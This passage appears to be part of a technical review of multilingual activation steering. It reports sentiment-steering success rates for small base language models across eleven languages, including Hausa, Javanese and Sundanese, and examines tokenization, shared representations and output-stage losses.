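They ran each word or phrase through the model by itself and averaged the hidden states of its tokens. At every layer, they then subtracted the average for negative words and phrases from the average for positive ones to get a vector for positive sentiment. Reversing its sign gives the vector for negative sentiment. The English version uses only English words, while the multilingual version pools words from all 11 languages. If the same spelling occurred in several languages, they dropped it when the ratings conflicted and otherwise counted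 it once.

To choose which layers to steer, they trained a linear probe at each layer to separate positive from negative words and ranked the layers by the probe's macro-F1. They tried steering at all layers, the top-ranked half and the top five.

Laurent and colleagues used XGBoost, a classifier made of many small decision trees, to choose which neurons (individual numbers in the hidden state) to steer. Each of the 100 trees had at most seven yes-or-no tests, so the classifier could use at most 700 of the 2,560 neurons in a Gemma or Qwen layer. They steered only the neurons it used, at the latest token before the model generated each new one. They chose the steering strength, α, by trying 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on 50 separate prompts.

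The test used 1,000 neutral sentences, such as "He turned on the computer". Google's Gemini wrote them in English and translated them into the other ten languages. Each model wrote two continuations of every sentence, each up to 128 tokens long, one under positive steering and one under negative. GPT-4.1 labelled the sentiment of each continuation, and a program called GlotLID identified its language. The success rate is the share of all continuations that have the target sentiment and are in the prompt's language.

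A model unaffected by the steering would still match the target sentiment sometimes. If 30 percent of its text were positive and 10 percent negative regardless of the target, it would match 20 percent of the time, averaged over the two targets. That average could never exceed 50 percent, since the same text can't be both positive and negative.

### Success rates in 11 languages

The models are base versions of Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. The table lists success rates in percent, first for the multilingual vector and then for the English one.

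| Language | Resources | Gemma | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | High | 94.3 / 95.0 | 45.1 / 44.5 | 65.8 / 66.4 |
| German | High | 90.5 / 90.7 | 46.1 / 45.4 | 53.4 / 53.8 |
| Chinese | High | 86.2 / 86.8 | 48.0 / 53.4 | 33.1 / 34.3 |
| Japanese | High | 76.8 / 80.2 | 23.5 / 23.9 | 18.9 / 20.8 |
| Indonesian | Middle | 82.0 / 82.3 | 46.8 / 42.9 | 37.0 / 38.6 |
| Icelandic | Middle | 66.8 / 62.3 | 10.9 / 12.1 | 23.1 / 20.0 |
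| Estonian | Middle | 77.8 / 78.0 | 23.5 / 19.2 | 25.4 / 22.1 |
| Basque | Middle | 60.7 / 54.7 | 12.2 / 9.2 | 20.4 / 19.6 |
| Hausa | Low | 58.9 / 54.6 | 2.1 / 1.8 | 9.6 / 9.3 |
| Javanese | Low | 37.9 / 37.8 | 9.8 / 10.2 | 4.2 / 4.7 |
| Sundanese | Low | 27.2 / 25.6 | 5.7 / 4.7 | 5.9 / 7.5 |

With the multilingual vector, Gemma's success rate falls from 94.3 percent in English to 58.9 in Hausa, 37.9 in Javanese and 27.2 in Sundanese. These three lower-resource languages also have the lowest scores in Qwen and Llama. Among the other languages, scores track resource level less closely, and Estonian scores at least as high as Japanese in all three models with that vector.

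The choice of model matters as much as the language. Sentiment control succeeds more often with Gemma in Hausa than with Qwen in any language, including English and Chinese.

Each figure is the best of the three layer settings, apparently chosen using the test prompts. With 2,000 continuations and a true rate near 50 percent, chance moves a score by about a point, and picking the best of three equally good settings adds nearly another point. These effects are too small to explain the gap between English and Hausa, but they could produce many of the small differences between the two vectors' scores.

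It also makes steering look easier than it would be for someone with no test data in the language. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that the best layer for steering varies by language and task, and that a poor choice can make results worse.

### Wrong sentiment and wrong language

A continuation can fail by having the wrong sentiment, being in the wrong language, or both. The appendices report the two rates separately. The last column below, calculated from the published figures, shows how often a text with the right sentiment was also in the right language. All figures are percentages for the multilingual vector.

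| Model and language | Right sentiment | Right language | Both | Right language, given right sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, English | 94.4 | 99.7 | 94.3 | 100 |
| Gemma, Basque | 61.9 | 95.2 | 60.7 | 98 |
| Gemma, Hausa | 64.4 | 90.1 | 58.9 | 91 |
| Gemma, Javanese | 62.7 | 64.5 | 37.9 | 60 |
| Gemma, Sundanese | 63.7 | 46.1 | 27.2 | 43 |
| Qwen, Hausa | 4.9 | 60.9 | 2.1 | 43 |
| Qwen, Javanese | 28.6 | 52.3 | 9.8 | 34 |
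| Qwen, Sundanese | 24.3 | 48.0 | 5.7 | 23 |
| Llama, Hausa | 16.2 | 75.7 | 9.6 | 59 |
| Llama, Javanese | 31.2 | 33.5 | 4.2 | 13 |
| Llama, Sundanese | 25.9 | 47.9 | 5.9 | 23 |

Gemma reaches the target sentiment almost equally often in Hausa, Javanese and Sundanese, about 30 percentage points less often than in English. Success differs widely between these three languages because Gemma stays in some of them more often than in others. If every Javanese continuation had been in Javanese with its sentiment unchanged, success would have risen from 37.9 to 62.7 percent, closing 25 of the 56 points that separate Javanese from English. In Hausa, always staying in the language would have closed only 5.5 of 35 points.

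In Hausa, Qwen fails mainly on sentiment. About 61 percent of its continuations are in Hausa, but only 4.9 percent have the target sentiment. Most of its text in the weaker languages stays neutral.

In Javanese, Llama's sentiment shift seems to succeed mostly when the model writes in another language, perhaps Indonesian or English. A third of all its continuations are in Javanese, but only 13 percent of the continuations with the right sentiment are. Counting sentiment alone would make Llama look more controllable in Javanese (31.2 percent) than in Hausa (16.2 percent), but it is less controllable in Javanese when the continuation must also be in the right language.

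The paper does not report how often unsteered continuations stay in the prompt's language. A small base model may switch out of Sundanese even without steering, and GlotLID may confuse short texts in related languages, so the wrong-language rates do not measure the damage done by steering.

Laurent and colleagues tested whether the chosen neurons matter, using 50 prompts each for Gemma in Hausa and Qwen in Javanese. When they instead steered the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers, Gemma's success fell from 56 to 16 percent. Qwen's sentiment accuracy fell from 27 to 12 percent, but its success fell only from 9 to 6 percent, a difference that chance could explain. So the selected neurons influence sentiment in both languages. But the random sets did not match the length of the added vector, which could account for part of the effect.

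### English-only and multilingual vectors

The English vector was built without any Hausa words, so using it on Hausa directly tests whether an intervention transfers. It succeeds in 54.6 percent of Gemma's Hausa continuations, which is good evidence that at least one model uses a direction related to valence when writing in both languages. Scores are low in Qwen and Llama, so the result doesn't hold for every model.

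Building vectors from words in many languages gives modest gains. Gemma gains the most, with 6.0 points in Basque, 4.5 in Icelandic and 4.3 in Hausa. Results improve in six of the nine combinations of a model and a lower-resource language and get worse in three, but only Gemma in Hausa changes by more than 1.6 points. Llama does slightly worse with multilingual vectors in both Javanese and Sundanese.

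According to the abstract, multilingual lexicons work better than English ones for mid- and low-resource languages. The evidence is fairly good for mid-resource languages, where the average gains of 2.5 points in Gemma, 2.5 in Qwen and 1.4 in Llama are all statistically significant. For low-resource languages, only Gemma's gain of 2.0 points is significant, and Llama's average falls by 0.6 points.

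English vectors do slightly better than multilingual ones in most well-resourced languages. The biggest difference is in Chinese, where Qwen scores 53.4 percent with the English vector and 48.0 percent with the multilingual one. Laurent and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's specialisation in Chinese, which they say makes it resistant to the "noise" of other languages. But the better vector came from English words. They extracted a Chinese vector to study its geometry but never steered with it, so the result doesn't show that a vector from Chinese words works best for Chinese.

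They also never steered with a vector built only from Hausa or Javanese words. Earlier evidence suggests that such a vector wouldn't necessarily work best. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) found that English vectors steered models better than vectors built in the output language. But *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) found that vectors transfer less well between languages whose representations are further apart, which would favour a Javanese vector for Javanese.

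Laurent and colleagues applied the English and multilingual vectors at different strengths, which also complicates the comparison between them. They used an α of 0.5 for the English vector in every model, but for the multilingual vector they used 0.75 in Gemma and Qwen and 1 in Llama. The lowest value they tried was 0.5 and the highest was 1, so better settings may lie outside that range.

They addressed this for Gemma in Hausa by shrinking the English vector to the length of the multilingual one and using the same α. The success rate rose from 54.6 to 56.1 percent, and to 56.5 percent when they also used the multilingual vector's layers and neurons. The multilingual vector reached 58.9 percent. So strength and placement account for 1.9 points of its 4.3-point advantage, leaving 2.4 points for direction. The remaining difference is statistically significant for sentiment accuracy but not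 for the success rate, the most important measure here.

### When strong steering breaks the text

Steering a model too strongly makes it stop producing meaningful text, a failure Laurent and colleagues call linguistic collapse. With the English vector at an α of 1, Llama answered a Javanese prompt by repeating "I. Not.", and Qwen repeated the syllable "Dak". When they steered all the neurons in only five layers, Qwen collapsed in German and Indonesian at an α of 0.2. Llama collapsed in English and Chinese under similar steering, so collapse isn't limited to lower-resource languages.

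With the selected neurons, the English vector often made output in other languages collapse at an α of 0.75 or more. The multilingual vector was generally safer, but it could also break Gemma's output at an α of 1. Laurent and colleagues think this happens because a vector sized for English is too large for the more compact representations of a language such as Javanese.

For Gemma, the paper compares a multilingual signal about 5,000 long with a "native Javanese norm" of about 2,000. The plot behind this comparison shows the lengths of steering vectors, so the 2,000 is the distance between the centroids of positive and negative Javanese words, not the length of Javanese hidden states, as the phrase could suggest. The English and Chinese vectors are the longest in Gemma, where lengths peak at over 10,000.

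The next table compares the size of the push with the distance between centroids, for Javanese and for a language where that distance is 10,000.

| α | Length added | Compared with Javanese distance | Compared with a distance of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,500 | 1.25 times | 0.25 times |
| 0.75 | 3,750 | 1.88 times | 0.38 times |
| 1 | 5,000 | 2.5 times | 0.5 times |

At full strength, the push is two and a half times the distance from negative to positive words in Javanese, but half the corresponding distance in the other language. Matching the push to the distance in each language would take an α of 0.4 in Javanese and 2 in the other. Both values are outside the range Laurent and colleagues tried, and they used one α for all the languages in a given model.

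These figures describe vectors over all the neurons, but the main experiments changed only the selected ones. The part of the vector added in Gemma peaks at a length of about 500. The ratio of 2.5 could still hold for the selected neurons if limiting the Javanese vector to them shortens it in the same proportion. The paper doesn't plot that part of the Javanese vector.

Collapse probably depends more on the length of the added vector relative to that of the hidden state it changes. In many models, each layer rescales its input before using it. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that the direction of a hidden state then matters far more to the next calculation than its length. Adding a vector of length 10 at right angles to a hidden state of length 100 turns the state by about 6 degrees, as does adding a vector of length 1,000 at right angles to a state of length 10,000.

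The length of Gemma's vectors therefore doesn't by itself explain why Gemma responds so well to steering, although Laurent and colleagues suggest that it does. If Gemma's hidden states are proportionally longer too, the longer vectors give it no advantage. The paper doesn't report hidden-state lengths for any model or language.

Adjusting strength to the language looks promising in work on other kinds of steering. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, steered models towards a language and a behaviour, such as humour or formality, at the same time. They kept the directions fixed but trained a small "gate" at each layer to calculate the strength from the current hidden state:

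strength = (gate weights · hidden state) + constant

With constant strengths, the average score over nine models was 70.6 in English and 26.5 in Arabic. With gates trained together for the language and the behaviour, the scores were 82.5 and 79.7, so most of the gap disappeared without changing the directions. The behaviour directions came from English data alone. But the gates needed example texts for training, and they also varied the strength by layer and token, not just by language. None of the nine languages tested is lower-resource.

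Simple scaling had a smaller effect for Bengali in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, which set the length of the added vector to the average length of the target language's hidden states. In Qwen3-8B, vectors built from Bengali text raised the rate of figurative language in Bengali output from 1.1 to 2.9 percent, while German vectors raised the rate in German output from 7.8 to 20.2 percent. In Ministral, however, the same method raised the Bengali rate from 8.3 to 20.6 percent.

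When applied to other languages in Qwen3-8B, the Bengali vectors raised the rate by an average of 18.9 points, so the vectors themselves were not the problem. The difficulty seems to arise when Qwen writes Bengali, though the automatic judge was also less accurate in that language. For sentiment, scaling might therefore keep more of Gemma's text in Javanese, but it is unlikely to help Qwen in Hausa, where most of the text is already coherent but stays neutral.

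### Why well-aligned vectors can still steer badly

The vectors for different languages point in nearly the same direction. The Javanese vector has a cosine similarity with the multilingual one of 0.987 in Gemma, 0.970 in Llama and 0.937 in Qwen. In Llama, the two are therefore 14 degrees apart, and 97 percent of the multilingual vector's length lies along the Javanese direction. Yet steering succeeds in Javanese only 4.2 percent of the time in Llama, less often than in Qwen, where the two vectors are less similar.

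One reason is that these cosines compare whole vectors, while steering uses only selected neurons. For example, the vectors (100, 3) and (100, −3) have a cosine of 0.998, but they steer in opposite directions if the classifier selects only the second neuron.

The English and multilingual vectors also act through largely different neurons. Laurent and colleagues examined one middle layer in each model and found that the Jaccard coefficient between the two sets of selected neurons was at most 0.34. Two vectors can be almost parallel overall and still change the model in quite different ways.

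The cosines may reflect something other than sentiment. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies massive activations, which are hidden states far larger than those of the surrounding tokens. In Qwen3-4B, the hidden state of an input's first token becomes this large at layer 7, and from then on it has almost the same direction whatever the input.

Laurent and colleagues used the base version of this model and gave it each lexicon entry alone, so the first token of every entry was also the first token of the input. An average over two tokens would contain half of the massive state, and an average over four would contain a quarter. If the massive state had a norm of 10,000 and its average share was 50 percent in positive words but 45 percent in negative ones, the steering vector would contain a component with a norm of 500 that came only from the difference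 in word length.

The token-count component would point the same way in every language where negative words tend to have more tokens than positive ones, perhaps because of prefixes like "un-". This alone would produce high cosines between those languages. A short Javanese vector might then mean only that positive and negative Javanese words have similar numbers of tokens.

Two details of the Qwen results fit this explanation. The vector reaches nearly its full length by layer 6, about where Shi and colleagues saw the massive state appear, and its length then stays flat. The neurons that best separate positive from negative words also carry less than 50 of the vector's total length of about 1,150. If that length were spread evenly, any 100 of the 2,560 neurons would carry about 230, so most of it must lie in other neurons.

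Neither paper tested this idea. Putting the same few neutral words before every lexicon entry and averaging only the entry's tokens would remove the first-token effect. If the cosines stayed above 0.9 and the Javanese vector stayed short, the evidence for a shared sentiment direction and a compact Javanese representation would be much stronger.

Good alignment also can't give the model abilities it lacks. Even if a vector points in the right direction for Javanese, the later layers still have to turn it into positive Javanese words. If Llama can produce few positive continuations in Javanese, the vector may instead make words from a language the model handles better more likely.

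### How reliable the scores are

GPT-4.1's sentiment labels are less reliable in Javanese than in English. One of the researchers judged the sentiment of 150 English continuations without seeing the labels, and these judgments matched GPT-4.1's labels 97 percent of the time. A native speaker did the same for 150 Javanese continuations, with 78 percent agreement.

Of the 50 Javanese texts that GPT-4.1 called positive, the speaker considered 36 positive, seven neutral and seven negative. GPT-4.1 also called 15 texts neutral that the speaker found positive or negative. It therefore counts some failures as successes and some successes as failures, and some of these errors will cancel out. The errors are too small to explain the fall from 94.3 percent in English to 37.9 percent in Javanese, especially since much of that fall comes from the language check. But they could easily hide a difference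 of one or two points between vectors. Laurent and colleagues report no such audit for Hausa or Sundanese.

The experiments did not measure fluency or relevance to the prompt, so a successful continuation isn't necessarily good writing. They also covered only base models with three to four billion parameters. Larger models may tolerate stronger steering, and models trained to follow instructions may respond differently.

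All 11 languages contributed words to the multilingual vector, so it was not tested in a new language. Gurgurov and colleagues tested their gates in six languages, including Hindi, that they had not used for training, and report that the method still worked. Those six have much more text than Hausa, so it is still unknown whether a pooled sentiment vector helps a lower-resource language outside the pool.

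### Tests of other kinds of steering

No other study covered here steers sentiment in Hausa, Javanese or Sundanese. The closest, *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026), uses steering to improve synthetic training texts in 11 languages, including Javanese and Sundanese. One of its vectors represents the target language, and the other represents the difference between human-written text and text machine-translated into another language and back.

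They trained a small classifier on the texts and measured how much steering changed its F1 on sentiment and topic classification. When the prompts had no worked examples, F1 changed by between −1.8 and +5.4 points in Javanese and between −1.2 and +6.9 points in Sundanese, using the best steering strength for each case. Steering can be useful in both languages, but the gains are small and depend on the model and layer.

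The suitable strength also differed between models. Llama 3.1 often collapsed at the higher end of a range from 1 to 4, while Gemma 2 remained stable at 100. Cegin and colleagues attribute this partly to Gemma's longer hidden states. This supports scaling the strength to the model as well as to the language.

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) tested whether steering can make a model answer in a chosen language. The score combines the share of answers in the right language with their relevance to the question. When steered by adding the difference between the average hidden states of two languages, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored above 90 in 19 of 32 languages, including Hindi. It scored 49.8 in Swahili, 15.6 in Maltese and 8.5 in Tibetan.

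When the researchers asked in English for an answer in the target language, the same model scored 83.8 in Swahili and 68.7 in Maltese, but only 33.5 in Tibetan. Llama could evidently write usable Swahili and Maltese, but the steering did not elicit that ability. Laurent and colleagues have no comparable prompting test, so some of their low scores in Javanese and Sundanese may also be due to the intervention rather than the models' writing ability.

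## Where processing of a lower-resource language breaks down

A model that fails to write a cheerful Hausa sentence may have processed the prompt incorrectly, may not represent cheerfulness clearly in Hausa, or may be unable to produce the Hausa words for it. Following a text through four stages can help separate these causes. The tokenizer splits the text into pieces, and the early layers turn the pieces into hidden states that partly match those for other languages. The hidden states must then distinguish different emotions, and the last layers must produce words in the right language. These stages overlap in real models, but each can fail in its own way.

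The best fine-tuned encoder scored less than half as well at recognizing emotions in Emakhuwa texts as in their Portuguese originals. An encoder writes no text, so it can't lose anything in the last stage. Unless translation changed many of the emotions, most of the loss must arise earlier.

Most of the evidence about individual stages concerns multilingual processing in general and comes from word translation, sentence completion and maths tasks. The few results on emotion are mostly about sentiment.

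### Splitting the text into tokens

Developers usually build a tokenizer by starting with small units, such as single characters, and repeatedly merging the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. They stop when the vocabulary reaches a set size, which is 32,000 tokens in Llama 2. If most of the sample is English, common English words become single tokens, while words from a language that rarely appears stay split into fragments. Because merges are based on frequency, not meaning, these fragments may not match the words' roots or endings.

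Laurent and colleagues counted the tokens in their neutral test sentences, which have the same content in all 11 languages. The table gives the average number of tokens for seven of the languages, relative to English.

| Language | Llama 3.2 | Qwen3 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.15 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| German | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.26 |
| Indonesian | 1.48 | 1.48 | 1.10 |
| Javanese | 1.69 | 1.70 | 1.48 |
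| Sundanese | 1.77 | 1.78 | 1.47 |
| Hausa | 1.83 | 1.78 | 1.60 |
| Icelandic | 2.06 | 2.07 | 1.77 |

A Hausa sentence needs 60 to 83 percent more tokens than its English version. Some of the difference may come from Hausa using more words, since these counts are per sentence.

Splitting an emotion word into fragments can make the emotion harder for a model to represent. In Hausa, happiness is "farin ciki", literally "white belly", and sadness is "baƙin ciki", "black belly". Suppose a tokenizer keeps the English word "happiness" whole but cuts "farin ciki" into "far", "in", "ci" and "ki". During training, the model can link the single English token directly to pleasant contexts. None of the four Hausa pieces is pleasant by itself, and "ci" and "ki" could also appear in the expression for sadness. The model has to combine the pieces before it can represent the emotion, and it has seen far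 fewer examples of how they combine. Rare English words such as "abhorrence" have the same problem.

Splitting words into more tokens can also distort measurements that average over a sentence. If an emotion word shifts one token's hidden state by 8 units and doesn't affect the others, the average shifts by 1 unit in an 8-token sentence but only half a unit in a 16-token sentence. Emotions would then seem closer together in the language with more tokens per sentence, even if the model represented the word itself equally well. The effect should be smaller in later layers, where the hidden states of other tokens may also carry information about the emotion.

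If tokenization were the main problem, a probe would do worst on texts whose emotion words are split into the most tokens, especially in early layers. Steering vectors built by averaging word representations would partly reflect the number of tokens per word. Generated text would contain misspelled or invented words, because the model must choose several tokens correctly in a row. If it had a 90 percent chance of choosing each token correctly, it would complete a four-token word only 66 percent of the time.

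The sentiment results suggest that tokenization is at most part of the explanation. In Gemma, steering success tends to fall as token counts rise (rank correlation −0.74 across the 11 languages), but languages whose text splits into more tokens also tend to have less training text. All three models split Icelandic into the most tokens, yet in each of them steering works better in Icelandic than in Javanese or Sundanese.

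### Mapping into shared middle layers

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) used a method called the logit lens to study the intermediate layers of Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7 percent English. A model normally converts only its last hidden state into scores for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to hidden states from earlier layers, which shows what token the model would produce if it stopped there.

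In one task, the researchers gave the model four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", to translate. In the largest version of Llama 2, which has 80 layers, no word stood out in the first 40. From layer 41 to layer 70, the English translation ("flower") had the highest probability. The Chinese word overtook it only in the last ten layers. The pattern was much the same in two smaller versions.

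The logit lens can show English words even when the hidden state is neutral between languages, so those words are not enough to conclude that Llama translates everything into English and works from there. In a toy model, each hidden state has two numbers, one for language (negative for English, positive for the other language) and one for how happy the meaning is. The output vector is (−1, 2) for the English word "happy" and (2, 1) for its translation, and a word's score is the dot product of its output vector with the hidden state. A hidden state of (0, 3) is neutral between the languages, but "happy" scores 6 and the translation scores 3. If the last layers add (4, 0), the scores change to 2 and 11, and the model writes the translation.

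Wendler and colleagues prefer the explanation that the middle layers represent concepts that lean towards English. They also found that the hidden states mostly point in directions that have little effect on the next word until about layer 70. The logit lens therefore does not show most of what those layers contain.

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* tested whether four models represent words in English before writing them in another language. The researchers checked whether the English equivalent of each word in the models' sentences appeared in earlier layers. For Mandarin, it did for 71 percent of words in Gemma 2, 69 percent in Mixtral, 55 percent in Llama 3.1 and 41 percent in Aya 23. English equivalents appeared more often for nouns and verbs than for grammatical words.

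The order matches the number of languages the study lists for each model (1, 5, 8 and 23), so more multilingual training may weaken the lean toward English. But the models differ in many other ways, and only Aya's list includes Mandarin, so Mandarin's inclusion can't explain the differences among the other three.

The same study also found evidence that content and language are partly separate. The researchers took a question about a country's capital, asked in two languages such as English and Dutch, and blended the hidden states from the two versions. The model's accuracy stayed between its accuracies in the two languages, and the main change was in the language of the answer.

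Neither study measures how alignment varies with each language's share of the training text. Llama 2's training text was 0.17 percent German and 0.13 percent Chinese, which are too close to be a useful test. Yet when the model only had to repeat a word, the Chinese word became probable as early as its English translation, while the German word became probable later than its translation. Wendler and colleagues suspect the tokenizer caused this difference, because all their Chinese test words were single tokens, compared with 43 percent of the German ones. How a tokenizer splits words may therefore affect the mapping separately from the amount of training text.

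Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* that the mapping can fail when the model processes the input. They asked Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to translate 400 words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages. Using the logit lens, they counted the concept as found if any of the later layers, excluding the last, produced a correct translation in any language except the source.

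Aya found the concept for 85 percent of Spanish words and 76 percent of Hindi words, but only 25 percent of Telugu words. Telugu is not an officially supported language for either Aya or Llama. Llama did much better on Telugu even though it supports far fewer languages overall, so a list of supported languages is a poor guide to which languages a model handles well.

Belay and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B did much better on English translations of Ethiopian texts than on the originals. For emotion, this is the best sign that information is lost when a model maps lower-resource input into its shared representations. But the mapping can work well enough for valence in a lower-resource language, since an English sentiment vector successfully steered more than half of Gemma's Hausa continuations.

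Partial and complete failures to map a language into the shared space could look different. If the model represents emotion in Hausa but in a separate format, a probe trained on Hausa will work on Hausa text while a probe trained on English will fail, even after each language's average is subtracted. A Hausa steering vector would also work better than an English one. If the model doesn't understand the Hausa text at all, both probes will fail, and the model may write a fluent reply that has little to do with the text.

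### Moving English examples towards another language

*Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (February 2026) tests whether a mismatch between languages inside the model affects its answers. Each prompt has six worked examples in English, followed by a question in another language. The researchers calculated a vector for each language by averaging the hidden states of texts in that language and subtracting the average for the same texts in English. Adding the vector for the question's language to the hidden states of the English examples moves them towards that language.

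The study covers 19 languages and three tasks. MGSM and MSVAMP consist of maths problems, and XNLI involves identifying how the meanings of two sentences are related. The table shows average accuracy in percent without steering, with steering, and with worked examples in the language of the question but no steering.

| Model | MGSM | XNLI | MSVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0 → 65.9 (68.2) | 61.4 → 64.3 (65.0) | 65.8 → 68.6 (70.1) |
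| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.0 → 71.8 (73.2) | 74.8 → 75.5 (74.5) | 75.2 → 76.7 (77.7) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.6 → 84.2 (84.7) | 72.7 → 74.7 (76.5) | 82.1 → 83.9 (83.0) |

Steering improves every average, by between 0.7 and 4.9 points. On MGSM, Llama does about as well with steering as it does when it first translates the examples into the target language (66.1 percent), and steering needs no extra text.

The gains from moving the English examples suggest that the model's own mapping is incomplete, since moving them would not help if the model already removed every difference between languages. In Llama, the most common choice was layer 5 of 32 for the maths tasks and layer 10 for XNLI, so the mismatch seems to matter most before or around the start of the shared middle layers.

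The evidence is weaker for individual lower-resource languages. With the Swahili vector, Llama's score on Swahili maths problems rose from 56.0 to 65.5 percent, one of the largest gains. But random vectors raised it to 61.5 percent and the Catalan vector to 64.3 percent, so most of the improvement didn't require a Swahili vector. The published scores are consistent with a test set of only 84 questions, in which case the Swahili gain would be eight more correct answers.

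Steering the examples can't help much if the model doesn't understand the question. On the same maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B scores 26.2 percent in Swahili after steering and 33.3 percent with Swahili examples, compared with 86.9 percent in German with German examples. Most of the gap between Swahili and German must come from something other than the language of the examples.

The study doesn't test the last stage either, because the reasoning in the worked examples is always in English. It also doesn't involve emotion, although a similar mismatch may exist there. In Xue and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B labelled German emotion sentences much better with German examples than with English ones. Adding a German language vector to the English examples would show how much of that difference comes from the mapping and how much from German examples being a better guide to the German labels.

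### Separating one emotion from another

A model can understand the topic of a Hausa text without representing fear and sadness differently. Pleasant and unpleasant words appear in different contexts in almost any text, so a model can learn a rough valence axis from relatively little data. Fear and sadness are both unpleasant, so to separate them a model needs enough examples where only one fits.

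Idioms make this harder because their meaning can't be worked out from the individual words. A model that has seen the Hausa idiom "baƙin ciki" only a few times might represent its literal meaning, "black belly", but not sadness.

Researchers also face a shortage of labelled texts. Suppose the average fearful and sad texts are 2 units apart along some direction, and individual texts typically vary by 10 units around their average. With 400 texts per emotion, the measured gap will typically be off by about 0.7, so it is easy to detect. With 16 texts per emotion, the error is about 3.5, which is larger than the gap itself. A probe could then fail even though the model separates the emotions well.

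If the model had not learned to distinguish fear from sadness, probes would confuse the two even with plenty of labelled examples, though they would still separate pleasant from unpleasant texts. Steering towards fear would produce generally unhappy text, and the model would mostly use a few broad emotion words in its own writing.

The most relevant emotion-related result concerns sentiment, which requires only a rough distinction between positive and negative. Qwen usually continued Hausa prompts in Hausa but rarely with the target sentiment. Laurent and colleagues infer that Qwen identifies the language but that its representation of sentiment in Hausa is too weak to steer. They didn't report a probe trained on Hausa alone, so their results don't rule out that Qwen represents the sentiment but fails to express it in its output.

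### Turning the result back into words

In the toy model, the middle layers can represent an emotion correctly while the output is still in the wrong language. The middle layers hold the state (0, 3), which represents happiness and is neutral between languages. If the last layers shift it only slightly towards the target language, to (0.5, 3), the English word "happy" scores 5.5 and its translation scores 4, so the model writes the English word.

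Even when the shift is large enough, the model may have learned the target word poorly. Suppose the translation of "happy" has the output vector (1.5, 0.5) instead of (2, 1), and a common neutral word in the same language has (2, 0). With a state of (4, 3), the neutral word scores 8 and the translation of "happy" scores 7.5, so the output is in the right language but loses the emotion.

Bafna and colleagues measured how often a model finds a concept but fails to express it. They divided the net number of words lost between the middle layers and the output by the total number of wrong answers. If a model finds 80 of 100 concepts but translates only 30 of those correctly, and none of the other 20, it has lost 50 words, which account for 71 percent of its 70 errors.

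By this measure, failures to express a concept the model had already found caused more than half of the errors in 65 percent of language pairs for Aya and 78 percent for Llama. These failures made up the largest share of errors when the target was a lower-resource language, reaching 91 percent when Llama translated from Spanish to Marathi. In a smaller test with four language pairs, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama found about as many concepts as the 8-billion version but expressed more of them correctly.

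The measure probably overstates the loss. The middle layers count as correct if any one of them produces a correct word in any of about 35 languages, while the final answer has to match a listed translation in the target language. The lists came from Google Translate, so they may also omit correct words in lower-resource languages. The target language also affected the earlier stages, since Aya found the concept 33 percentage points less often when translating from Spanish to Amharic than from Spanish to English.

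A shortage of language-specific neurons, which are active mainly when a model processes one language, may be one cause of losses when the model turns shared representations back into words. Bafna and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tianyi Tang and colleagues, among others, as finding such neurons only in later layers. Laurent and colleagues cite the same study for the idea that these neurons both map a language into the shared space and later turn the result back into words. They suggest that models without robust neurons for a lower-resource language will be hard to steer in it, but they didn't test this by switching such neurons off.

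The sentiment results fit both failures in the toy model. After Javanese prompts, Gemma often expressed the right sentiment but in the wrong language, while Qwen's Hausa text mostly stayed neutral. The steering could have caused either problem, so these results are not proof of a loss at the output stage.

The evidence would be clearer if a probe could accurately detect the emotion in the middle layers when the model's own Hausa text doesn't express it. The model might also choose the correct emotion from a numbered list but be unable to name it in Hausa. Steering would then change the probe's output more than the model's writing.

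### An experiment to locate the loss

To find where a particular model loses information about emotion when processing Hausa, researchers could collect 1,200 short texts by Hausa speakers on six topics, with 200 texts for each of six emotions. Other Hausa speakers would label the emotions. Bilingual speakers would then translate the texts into English, and the researchers would keep only the pairs in which the translation preserved the emotion. They would use half the texts to train probes and choose layers, and test on the other half.

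The first comparison would measure the effect of tokenization by splitting the English texts into as many tokens as their Hausa versions and checking how much a probe's accuracy fell. This would probably overestimate the effect, because the model was rarely trained on English words split in unusual ways. A small fall would therefore be good evidence that tokenization isn't the main cause.

They would then train probes on the Hausa hidden states to identify the topic and the emotion, and ask the model to name the emotion in Hausa. Next, they would run the model on the English and Hausa versions of each text, each followed by the same question in Hausa. At the last token of the question, they would copy a middle-layer hidden state from the English run into the Hausa run. If this made the Hausa answer correct, the later layers must be able to express the emotion in Hausa, and the loss must come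 earlier.

The figures below are invented percentages of correct answers that show the pattern each kind of failure would produce. Guessing would score about 17 percent in every row.

| Test | Hausa text not understood | Emotions not separated | Emotion lost on the way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for topic | 25 | 80 | 80 |
| Probe for emotion | 20 | 35 | 75 |
| Model's answer in Hausa | 18 | 30 | 30 |
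| Answer after copying the English state | 70 | 70 | 32 |

A real model would probably show a mixture. Bafna and colleagues' calculation could estimate how much of the loss occurs when the model produces its answer. In the last column, if the emotion probe is right for all the texts that the model answers correctly, 45 of every 70 wrong answers (64 percent) involve an emotion that the model represented but did not express. Choosing the probe's layer in advance would avoid counting a success whenever any one of several middle layers happens to be right.

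The researchers should repeat the experiment in German, because models lose some of the emotion in well-resourced languages too. They should also test a second model, since Aya and Llama differed so much on the same Telugu words.
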